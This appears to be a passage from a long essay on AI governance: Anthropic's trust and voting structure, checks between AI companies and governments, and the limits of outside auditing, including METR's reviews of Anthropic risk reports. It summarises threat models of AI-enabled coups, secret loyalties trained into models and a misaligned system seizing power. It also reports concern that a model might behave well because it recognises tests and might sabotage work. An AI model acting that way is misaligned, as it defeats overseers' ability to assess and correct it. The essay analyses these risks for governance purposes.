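Anthropic presents this as another form of stewardship. It told investors that the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A founder who has given most of the money away has less reason to chase profit. But the founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. They may be sincere about safety but poorly placed to judge their own performance, and supporters of outside audits make the same complaint about companies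 generally.

The arrangement gives very large investors little say in electing directors. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, but their Class N stock carries no general vote. Both still have influence because they sell Anthropic computing power and their contracts set conditions for some of its funding. Some of Google's money, for example, depends on Anthropic's revenue. The trust keeps impatient investors from voting directors out, but directors must still deal with any shortage of cash.

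### Three disputes

Suppose Anthropic's share price halves after the company delays a model, and the public holders unite against management. They nominate a candidate for one of the three seats filled by the general vote. Even if every Class A share backs the candidate, including the founders' shares, the candidate gets 49.9% of the vote and loses. A proposal to speed up releases would fail in the same way, and the public holders have no vote on the trust's four seats. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned investors in its filing, before they bought, that their votes would generally not change the result.

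Public shareholders could still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reward its staff with stock. Supporters of the structure think it should work this way, since the directors can disappoint investors for the sake of safety. But public shareholders who thought the company was being reckless would be just as powerless.

A split among the founders would give the public holders more influence. A majority of the founders who remain in their joint company must agree on how to cast its 50.1%. Seven founders can deadlock only if someone abstains, so a deadlock is more likely after one leaves and the other six split three to three. In a deadlock, the founders' votes follow the Class A vote. If 60% of Class A votes are for a proposal, 60% of the founders' special votes also count for it, and it passes with 60% overall, just as it would if the Class F share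 did not exist.

Even then, the founders would have some influence. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares in October, together roughly a tenth of the company, and they can vote these however they like. Dario Amodei can also vote shares belonging to two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These shares could decide a close contest. Public holders could still win at most three of the seven seats, because a split among the founders doesn't affect the trust.

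A dispute between the trustees and the company over a director would be the most revealing. One of the trust's four seats, the "designated" seat, has special rules. According to 凤凰网's summary of TechCrunch's account, the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice for this seat, and can object if they try to remove its holder without alleging misconduct. The employees then decide. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the company planned to give its staff tie-breaking votes on some issues.

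The trustees get their director if the employees side with them, but presumably have to propose someone else if the employees side with the committee. The trustees can fill three of the other six seats without anyone's approval, and the general vote, which the founders control, fills the remaining three, so the designated director gives the trust its majority. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and the employees can together overrule the trust, but that is true only of the designated director's seat.

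Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. She is Anthropic's president, a co-founder, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects companies to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts "controlled" companies. Anthropic counts as controlled because the trust elects most of its board, so an executive may sit on the committee.

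There is a reasonable case for giving employees the deciding vote. Four or five trustees with no money at stake could make a bad choice without suffering for it, while the staff know the company well, and many of them presumably joined because they cared about safety. The founders hold no Class E stock, so they cannot vote in this contest, but they employ the people who can. Many employees also own shares that would lose value if a new director slowed the company down, and they forfeit their Class E stock if they leave for a competitor. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive against the board in 2023, and employees at Anthropic might well do the same.

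These rules also determine whether the trustees could replace the people in charge. The trustees cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. That would take the votes of four of the seven directors, so all four of the trust's directors would have to agree if the other three objected. If some of those four refused, the trustees could freely replace up to three of them, but might need the employees' support to replace the designated director. Even after being dismissed as chief executive, Amodei could remain a director if the founders kept electing him.

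The trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board, but for at least five months in 2026 an empty seat left their directors unable to outvote the others. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops.

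### How the trust could end

For several years critics could not tell how easily stockholders could get rid of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that investors could override it. When loops examined the charter in early October 2026, it gave them no way to do this without the trustees' consent, so any such power had to be in the agreement that governs the trust, which Anthropic had not published.

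Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its preliminary prospectus on 26 October. According to TechCrunch's account of that filing, as relayed by 凤凰网, the trust can end if holders of 85% of the ordinary stock vote to end it, or if the trustees decide to give up their role and the board approves. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November, and the final prospectus came later. The 85% figure is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic intended in October, but the terms that bind the listed company may differ.

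If the threshold did survive, investors would find it very hard to reach, partly because many small stockholders never vote. The founders could also nearly block the attempt by themselves. Amazon's and Google's stock, 28% of the company, normally carries no vote, so by a rough calculation the founders hold 14% of the voting stock. They would need slightly more than 15% to stop an 85% majority. Their share will shrink as they give stock away, but for now outside investors pose little threat to the trust unless the founders turn against it too.

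The founders' control is easier to end. It lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days, and they can give it up ten years after the listing. Ordinary stockholders would then elect three directors, and the trustees would still elect four. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. That would be a much bigger job than the trustees have now, and the trustees who do it may not have been chosen yet.

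Anthropic has also planned for the possibility of someone who is not committed to its mission acquiring the Class T share. Reuters reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This is a fairly weak safeguard because stockholders can do little to enforce those provisions.

Some information that would help outsiders judge the trust remains private. The trust does not have to make its own public filings, and its trustees need not disclose what advice they gave, what information they asked for or whether the company refused to provide it. In early October, loops pointed to an unpublished "Voting Agreement" that might have bound the trustees to choose directors in a certain way. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Voting agreements usually end when a company goes public, so this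 one may no longer matter.

Anthropic also blacked out parts of its supply and financing contracts, including the revenue targets it must meet to receive Google's money. Without those targets, outsiders can't work out how much funding the company might lose if its directors held back a model for a few months.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI gives its stewards more formal power than Anthropic does. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose four out of seven, one of them subject to challenge. No founders' share or employee vote limits the foundation's power over the board, at least in the arrangements that Stokel-Walker describes.

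The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees lack this power. With it, stewards could act on a danger that the company's framework had missed, without first replacing anyone. An agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirms both the committee's power and the foundation's control over directors.

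Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal staff group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to notice if that decision is bad and step in. To do this, its members would need prompt access to the test results and enough confidence in their own reading of them to overrule the people who ran the tests.

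OpenAI's design is weaker on financial incentives. The foundation owns 26% of the business, so halting a valuable model would reduce the value of its stake and the amount it can give to charity. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so in a dispute they would be overseeing themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But with so many directors on both boards, she says, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

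Anthropic's trust can choose directors but has no right to profits. A separate Public Benefit Fund received Class N stock, which has no general vote and was worth about 5% of the company. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund gives Anthropic a way to donate money but doesn't restrain the company, because Anthropic owns it outright. Keeping the fund separate from the trust does at least let the trustees vote for caution without shrinking a charity's endowment.

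OpenAI has tried to make some of its overseers more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He is a prominent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), and he attends the commercial board's meetings as an observer without a vote. The foundation now has a director who understands the technical risks and can hear the company's plans early, as the case for stewards calls for. Anthropic's trust, which has an economist, a physicist and experts in health and foreign policy, does not obviously have such a member.

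## The case for limits in both directions, and the case for leaving the last word to elected government

The directors who decide whether a model is safe enough to release also decide whether to sell it to a government, and on what terms. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model that can piece together every citizen's purchases and movements, and the agency's lawyers find no statute that forbids this. On one view, the company may refuse, and everyone is safer if it can. On the opposing view, elected officials should decide, and a company that dislikes the law should argue for changing it.

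### Where the idea of mutual limits comes from

Madison argued in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that a constitution should not rely on officials being good, since "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Each branch, he wrote, needs the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. Ambitious officials will then defend the powers of their office because those powers are also their own. Madison also warned that if the legislature controlled the pay of judges or the executive, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". By that standard, a developer that earned half its revenue from defence contracts would be a poor check on the defence department.

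Madison's argument only partly applies to AI companies. He was setting public officials against each other, under a constitution that gave each of them some power. He also expected them to gain personally by resisting each other, whereas a company usually gains by agreeing to a large customer's requests. An AI company that turns down a government contract needs some other motive, such as its leaders' convictions or the fear that its best researchers will resign.

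The economist John Kenneth Galbraith looked for restraints of this kind in the market. In a 1952 chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he argued that economists had wrongly expected only rival sellers to restrain a powerful seller. In industries with a few giant firms, the restraint often came from the people the firms dealt with. American steel companies still worked their men twelve hours a day in the early 1920s, which gave them a reason to form a union. Retail chains got lower prices from large manufacturers by keeping them unsure of the next order or by threatening to make the goods themselves. Galbraith called this countervailing power and thought it tended to appear by itself because the weaker side had something to gain by organising.

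A government can use the retailers' methods on AI companies by playing developers off against each other or building its own models. Galbraith is less encouraging about companies restraining governments. He found that strong buyers lose their leverage when demand is so high that sellers have plenty of other customers. A developer with more customers than it can serve could therefore refuse a government, but its ordinary customers would also have little power over it.

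Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply a similar idea to whole countries in their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue, according to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, that a state that is too weak cannot protect people from each other, a state that is too strong oppresses them, and liberty survives only in the narrow space between. According to a review for the Cato Institute, staying in that space takes constant effort because society's control over the state has to grow whenever the state takes on new tasks. If AI makes governments much more capable, the checks on them must become stronger too.

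A company probably cannot play that role. Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty comes from people mobilising to defend it, not from "checks and balances or from clever institutional design". The book's American examples include the civil rights and women's rights movements. An AI company run by its founders and a few trustees looks more like another elite institution than a popular movement. It might give such a movement time or information, but could hardly replace one.

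In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose "tripartism", in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third party. The group has the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in their negotiations, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where an elected union representative goes round the site with the inspector, asks questions at the meeting afterwards, and can take the employer to court if the inspector unreasonably declines to.

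Illinois's audit law falls well short of this, since it gives outside groups little more than a redacted report. Tripartism also gives little support to AI companies that want more power for themselves, because in an ordinary regulatory dispute the company is the party being supervised. The company could be the third party only when a government agency's conduct needs watching. Self-interest would not disqualify it, since Ayres and Braithwaite would let an association of car rental firms defend car quality standards.

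### Seizing power without many helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the argument specific to AI in their 2025 Forethought report on coups. A coup has always needed many people, not only soldiers, to do work such as driving tanks, guarding ministries and keeping the electricity on. Any of them can desert or warn the intended victims. Once AI systems can do this work, a would-be dictator no longer has to persuade people to do it.

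The report describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone at an AI company could train secret loyalties into models that an army later buys. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use the systems' skill at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design to overpower everyone else. Since the danger could start in a company or in a government, the report recommends that both adopt safeguards.

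It recommends that companies write and enforce rules against using their models in a coup, audit the models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

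Some of these safeguards are much easier to state than to build. If an officer asks a model to plan troop movements around a parliament, the model may not have enough information to tell whether the officer wants to protect the parliament or seize it. A secret loyalty would be hard to find because its makers could design it to appear only in circumstances no tester thinks to try.

Buying from several suppliers also makes it harder for companies to restrain governments. If three developers supply an army, a secret loyalty in one developer's models does not give that developer control of the army. But the army can manage without any one of them, so a developer that refuses an abusive request may lose the contract without preventing the abuse. Refusal works only if all three developers would refuse the same request, which is more likely when a law sets the limit than when each company decides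 alone.

The urgency of these limits depends on how soon AI can replace people in the jobs a coup requires. In 2026 armies and ministries still depend on people. The protection this provides could fade gradually, though. A ruler who needs two thousand loyal followers instead of two hundred thousand has a far easier task, even if AI never replaces the last two thousand.

In the online discussion of Forethought's report, one participant added that anyone who seizes power with AI must trust it and cannot easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system might well take power for itself. If so, even a ruthless official has a selfish reason to want limits on military AI. This motive is an unreliable safeguard, though, because people who attempt coups tend not to be cautious.

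### The case for elected government

Someone could accept the argument about coups and still object to letting companies set the limits. Elected officials have to face voters, ask the legislature for money and defend their decisions in court. A company's directors answer to whoever elects them, and at Anthropic those are the trustees and a company owned by the seven founders. A voter who thinks Anthropic is too reluctant or too eager to help the army cannot remove any of these people.

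Suppose a state legislature spends a year debating whether the police may use AI to identify faces in a crowd, and decides to allow it with a warrant. The leading supplier then forbids all police use in its terms of sale. The supplier's rule may be wiser than the legislature's, but a few executives have replaced a public decision with their own. The opponents who lost in the legislature get the outcome they wanted through a company decision on which the other side had no vote.

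Executives with very different values would also gain the power to set conditions. If a company can withhold its models because it fears mass surveillance, it can also withhold them because its founder dislikes the government's tax policy. People who admire one company's conditions may not want the technology executive they trust least to have the same power.

In practice, a general who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will keep working until the operation ends and that the supplier will not reinterpret the contract in the meantime, because soldiers could die otherwise.

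Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation. Dario Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee, and had committed Anthropic to doing so. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but points out that banks have supervisors in their offices only because the government requires it. Amodei would agree with some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls on governments to make the evaluators compulsory and writes that society must have a say in how AI is used.

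The case for leaving the last word to elected government is very strong while elections, courts and legislatures are working. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about an official who plans to escape all three. The case is much weaker then, because an official who seized power in a coup might replace the judges before a court ruled on it.

"The government" also covers several bodies that often disagree. The democratic argument supports giving the last word to the legislature and the courts much more than to a defence official who announces that some use of a model is lawful. The law may not cover that use simply because nobody foresaw the technology, as with AI analysis of the personal data that agencies buy. If the programme is secret, the people it affects may never learn enough to challenge it in court.

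Ayres and Braithwaite, who want to give private groups real power, reach a similar position. They insist that courts independent of the government hear appeals against regulators, and that elected representatives watch the whole process and be able to change it by law. Supporters of mutual limits can accept this, as long as a company may refuse to help until the legislature or a court has decided.

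### Does a company need a mandate to refuse?

Refusing to help requires less authority than giving orders, because the person refused can still ask someone else. A printer doesn't need a public mandate to turn down a pamphlet. The steelworkers' union and the grocery chains in Galbraith's account were also unelected, yet they restrained firms far larger than their own members or shops.

This defence works well for a small company with many rivals, though its refusal does not restrain anyone if the government can turn to one of them. The defence works badly for a company that makes the only model capable of a particular task, because the government has nobody else to ask and the refusal settles the matter. The legitimacy objection is therefore strongest where a company's refusal would be most effective.

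A company's refusal can partly resolve this conflict if it forces the government to ask openly for the power it wants, because the refusal can then change the outcome without being final. If an agency has to ask the legislature for money to build its own surveillance model, or for a law that compels suppliers to help, elected representatives decide a question that officials might otherwise have settled in secret. Being able to cause a delay and some publicity gives a private firm considerable power, but much less than a veto would.

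A legislature could also give companies a mandate, for example by listing a few uses of AI, such as interfering with an election, and protecting any supplier that refuses to assist with them. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) discusses two proposals for choosing which private groups should have a public role. In the first, political parties would say in their election programmes which groups they would recognise and on what terms. In the second, each citizen would get a voucher to give to a preferred group, and the state would recognise the groups that collected the most. Either method would let voters withdraw the role later, which they cannot do when a company has given itself the role.

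Ayres and Braithwaite also want the guardian's position to be "contestable", meaning that a rival group can take over if the first becomes lazy or corrupt. AI companies compete for customers, but no rival group can replace Anthropic's trustees if they guard the public interest badly, because the trustees choose their own successors. Ayres and Braithwaite admit in *Tripartism* that their case is purely theoretical. A published reply, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups influence regulation. This objection is stronger for a frontier developer, which has far more money to spend on influence than most unions or consumer groups.

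### Refusing to sell and controlling use

A company that sells to an army on conditions limits what the army may do with a tool it already has, whereas a company that has never sold to the army leaves it as capable as before. The army agreed to the conditions, however, and could have declined them. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon concerned such conditions. They can outlast the officials who accepted them, but a new government can usually end the contract and look for another supplier, so voters still have some influence, though it takes effect slowly.

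Control during use is harder to defend. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, its staff might be able to read an agency's requests and cut off an operation they dislike. They would be deciding a matter of national security in a hurry, with little knowledge of the circumstances and no public record. If the model runs on a secret government network instead, the developer has to rely largely on the customer's honesty.

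Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests by itself. The company decides on these refusals in advance, but they take effect in the middle of a customer's task. Forethought's proposals rely on this form of control over use, because a model that refuses to help with a coup would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire.

The democratic objection to such a refusal is weak if the company publishes the rule, tells customers about it before they buy, and keeps it narrow. A model that refuses to help cancel an election does not stop a constitutional government from doing anything it is entitled to do, but a company whose model refuses to help plan any military operation is making a much larger choice on the public's behalf. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as surveillance that is legal but that legislators have never seriously considered.

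A company would also do better with several mild responses than with one drastic one. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator whose only penalty is too severe for most offences will seldom be able to use it, and firms will learn to ignore the threat. They recommend penalties ranging from persuasion to the loss of a licence. A developer whose only option was to cut off every public customer, including hospitals, would have the same problem. Milder options include objecting in private, refusing a single use, declining to renew a contract, informing a legislative committee and going to court. The last two are especially attractive because they leave the final decision with public bodies.

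### Could the two sides collude?

All of this assumes that governments and AI companies will want to restrain each other, but they might cooperate instead. A government can offer contracts, light regulation and protection from competitors, and a company can offer surveillance, cyberweapons and political support. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces this worry to the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1971 that the state's power is a potential resource or threat to every industry, so companies have good reason to seek control of it.

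Ayres and Braithwaite show how an agency can be captured without anyone paying a bribe. They borrow an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory can reduce its pollution sincerely or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible or strict:

| Factory | Agency | Sulphur removed | Cost to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Flexible | 100 tons | $2 million |
| Evades | Flexible | 50 tons | $1 million |
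| Cooperates | Strict | 125 tons | $4 million |
| Evades | Strict | 75 tons | $3 million |

An agency that cares only about sulphur will be strict with a factory that evades, because strictness removes another 25 tons. If the two expect to deal with each other for years, the factory has reason to cooperate from the start. Capture changes what the agency cares about. Ayres and Braithwaite give the factory's interests a weight, α, in the agency's goals, which runs from 0 for an independent agency to 1 for an agency that wants whatever the factory wants. The public's interests get the remaining weight, 1 − α.

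Suppose each ton removed is worth $40,000 to the public. Getting strict with an evading factory then gains the public $1 million and costs the factory another $2 million. The agency will get strict only if (1 − α) × 1 is greater than α × 2, which means α must be less than one third. An agency that gives the factory's interests a weight of 0.4 will let it evade, even though it still gives more weight to the public's. An AI regulator could give a developer's interests this much weight without any bad intent, for example because it believes the country's security depends on the success of its leading developer.

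Conditions in the AI industry favour this kind of closeness. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies than to prosecute them when the agencies supervised few companies, covered a single industry, had the same inspectors deal regularly with the same companies, and drew many inspectors from the industry. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and embedded evaluators would see the same staff every day. Many people qualified to inspect a developer have presumably worked for one, or would like to. Karpf expects that evaluators paid a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

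Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the Australian pattern does not prove capture, because long relationships also build the trust that makes honest cooperation possible. Regulators traditionally rotate inspectors to guard against corruption, but rotation destroys some of that trust. Ayres and Braithwaite even argue that a little capture can be useful if it stops an agency from imposing pointless costs on a firm that is already cooperating. Reiss (2012) also argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question. There is very little evidence either way for frontier AI.

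Amodei's plan to slow AI development shows how hard it can be to tell cooperation from collusion. He wants frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and says that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. An agreement may be the only way to slow the race, because any company that slows down alone loses business to the others. But it would also mean that the leading companies compete less, with government approval. Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the race.

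In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. The third party can be captured too, so he and Ayres want several groups to compete for the role. For deals between a government and an AI company, opposition legislators may be the best candidates. They have a public mandate and the personal motive that Madison looked for, since exposing a corrupt deal could help them win the next election. They would still need the means to investigate, including access to secret contracts and unredacted audit reports, and they would be less eager to do so if the company had donated to both parties.

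## Can an outside auditor find out what an AI company is doing?

Opposition legislators who suspect a bad deal between an agency and a developer can expose it only if someone has seen the evidence. Supporters of compulsory audits want an outside examiner to look for it. People who put more faith in stewards inside the company doubt that an outsider will see much beyond what the company chooses to show, and argue that a director can demand the rest. An audit checks a company only if the auditor sees enough to notice a problem and is free to disclose it. By late 2026, outside reviewers had made more progress in gaining access than in getting permission to publish what they found.

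### How much a reader must take on trust

An "audit" could mean three weeks of questioning a chatbot or several years of inspectors reading a company's internal messages. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers can tell which kind of audit they are reading about.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Time and rough cost | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
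| 1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself |
| 2 (moderate) | Partial access to the workings of the main systems; samples of test logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | That the parts sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
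| 3 (high) | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips themselves, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

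Suppose a developer says it held back a new model until the model passed a test for biological risk. At level 1, the auditor would read the company's policy, query the model, and largely take the company's word that it followed the policy. At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the tests and look up who approved the release. At level 3, the auditor would have followed the decision as the company made it. At level 4, the auditor would also inspect the hardware, in case the company had secretly trained another, untested model.

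Only the lower half of this scale is practical so far. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and called level 4 infeasible. They say audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch fraud. So even the best audit possible in 2026 would have to assume that the developer was not lying. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, which makes their admission of these limits more convincing.

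A company can mislead an auditor without meaning to. The auditor might correctly find that the company's main product is safe, while engineers use a more capable model internally with fewer safeguards. The company might loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Or it might protect its product well but leave its model weights poorly secured, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, because the auditor has treated one part of the company as if it were the whole. To catch them, they recommend continuously monitoring the things that change fastest.

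Practice at the end of 2025 fell far short of this. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract. The developer's published account of the testing sometimes did not name them. Few evaluators looked at how the company made decisions.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Good access achieves little if auditors would rather not report what they find. Economists tested this in Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, picked at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

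For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these repeat measurements earned more.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. In response, plants cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

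AI auditors will have much the same incentives. An Illinois developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system, and an auditor with only a handful of possible clients has even more reason to keep each of them happy. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant, so an honest report could have far worse consequences there than the small fines in Illinois.

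The repeat measurements are harder to copy in an AI audit. A second engineer could measure a chimney again and show that the first had lied, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people, so two honest auditors may disagree about it. Some questions in an AI audit do have right answers, such as whether the company ran the test it described and whether the model it tested is the one it sells. A state could send a second team to check a random sample of these answers, which would at least make auditors careful about them. Their judgement of how dangerous the model is would remain almost impossible to check until something went wrong.

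Randomly assigning auditors would also be difficult. Gujarat had enough trained auditors to cover hundreds of plants, but very few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and some of those already work closely with such a developer.

### Audits of online platforms and company accounts

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of a different group of technology companies, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor to examine whether it meets its duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks it creates for society. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the year before the audit, and must agree not to sell any in the year after. This rule is stricter than anything in the Illinois law. The company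 can remove confidential passages from the public report, but the European Commission gets the complete version.

The first reports appeared in late 2024, many of them by the large accounting firms. Auditors found that several of the biggest platforms had failed some of their duties. They could check fairly easily whether a platform had a working complaints form, but vaguer duties, such as doing enough about risks to elections, were much harder to assess, and auditors often relied on the platform's own interpretation of what the law required. Auditors of AI companies will face the same problem whenever a safety framework promises "appropriate" safeguards.

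The audits also did not prompt the most prominent case. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports came out, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. Part of the case concerned the blue check marks that X sold to users, which anyone could see. Auditors should be more useful when the evidence is inside the company, as most evidence about a frontier model is.

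Financial auditors have long had deep access to companies' private records and can still miss large frauds. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years EY had accepted a trustee's documents as proof of large deposits without confirming them directly with the bank in Singapore that supposedly held the money. In the terms of *Frontier AI Auditing*, EY took the company's representations on trust when it could have checked them. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as banks and listed firms.

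After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but this is still a poor result for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body to inspect AI auditors, but Illinois does not have one.

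### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest record of outsiders examining a frontier developer comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR is funded by donations, so it avoids much of the conflict of interest that corrupted auditing in Gujarat. But it depends on developers for access, and they also give it free use of their models for its research.

Much of METR's work at Anthropic has involved reviewing risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first level 1 audits.

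A longer review in early 2026 covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, would sabotage people's work in ways that later led to disaster. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared five passages that it removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disagreed with much of the reasoning. METR thought that the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Its recommendations included monitoring nearly all use of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, instead of 10%.

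The evidence about Opus 4.6's limits came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its sabotage review, METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured the five, but accepted that all of them had changed their minds.

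By its next review, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the surveyed employees never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticised the company for counting a missing response as a negative one. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest probability anyone could choose in the survey was "less than 50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

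METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

This case shows the value of outside review. METR caught a false statement in a safety document, publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement. But METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic told it, and it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A level 2 auditor would presumably have asked for all 16 responses at the start. METR also relied on the record from months of public use, which doesn't exist for a model that a company has not released.

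METR's access has since grown, though unevenly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described the review as "relatively lightweight", since the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from.

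A much deeper study followed in November. METR had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw internal data on how unreleased models performed, the computing power used to train them, and staffing. The study is close to level 2 in length and range of evidence, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

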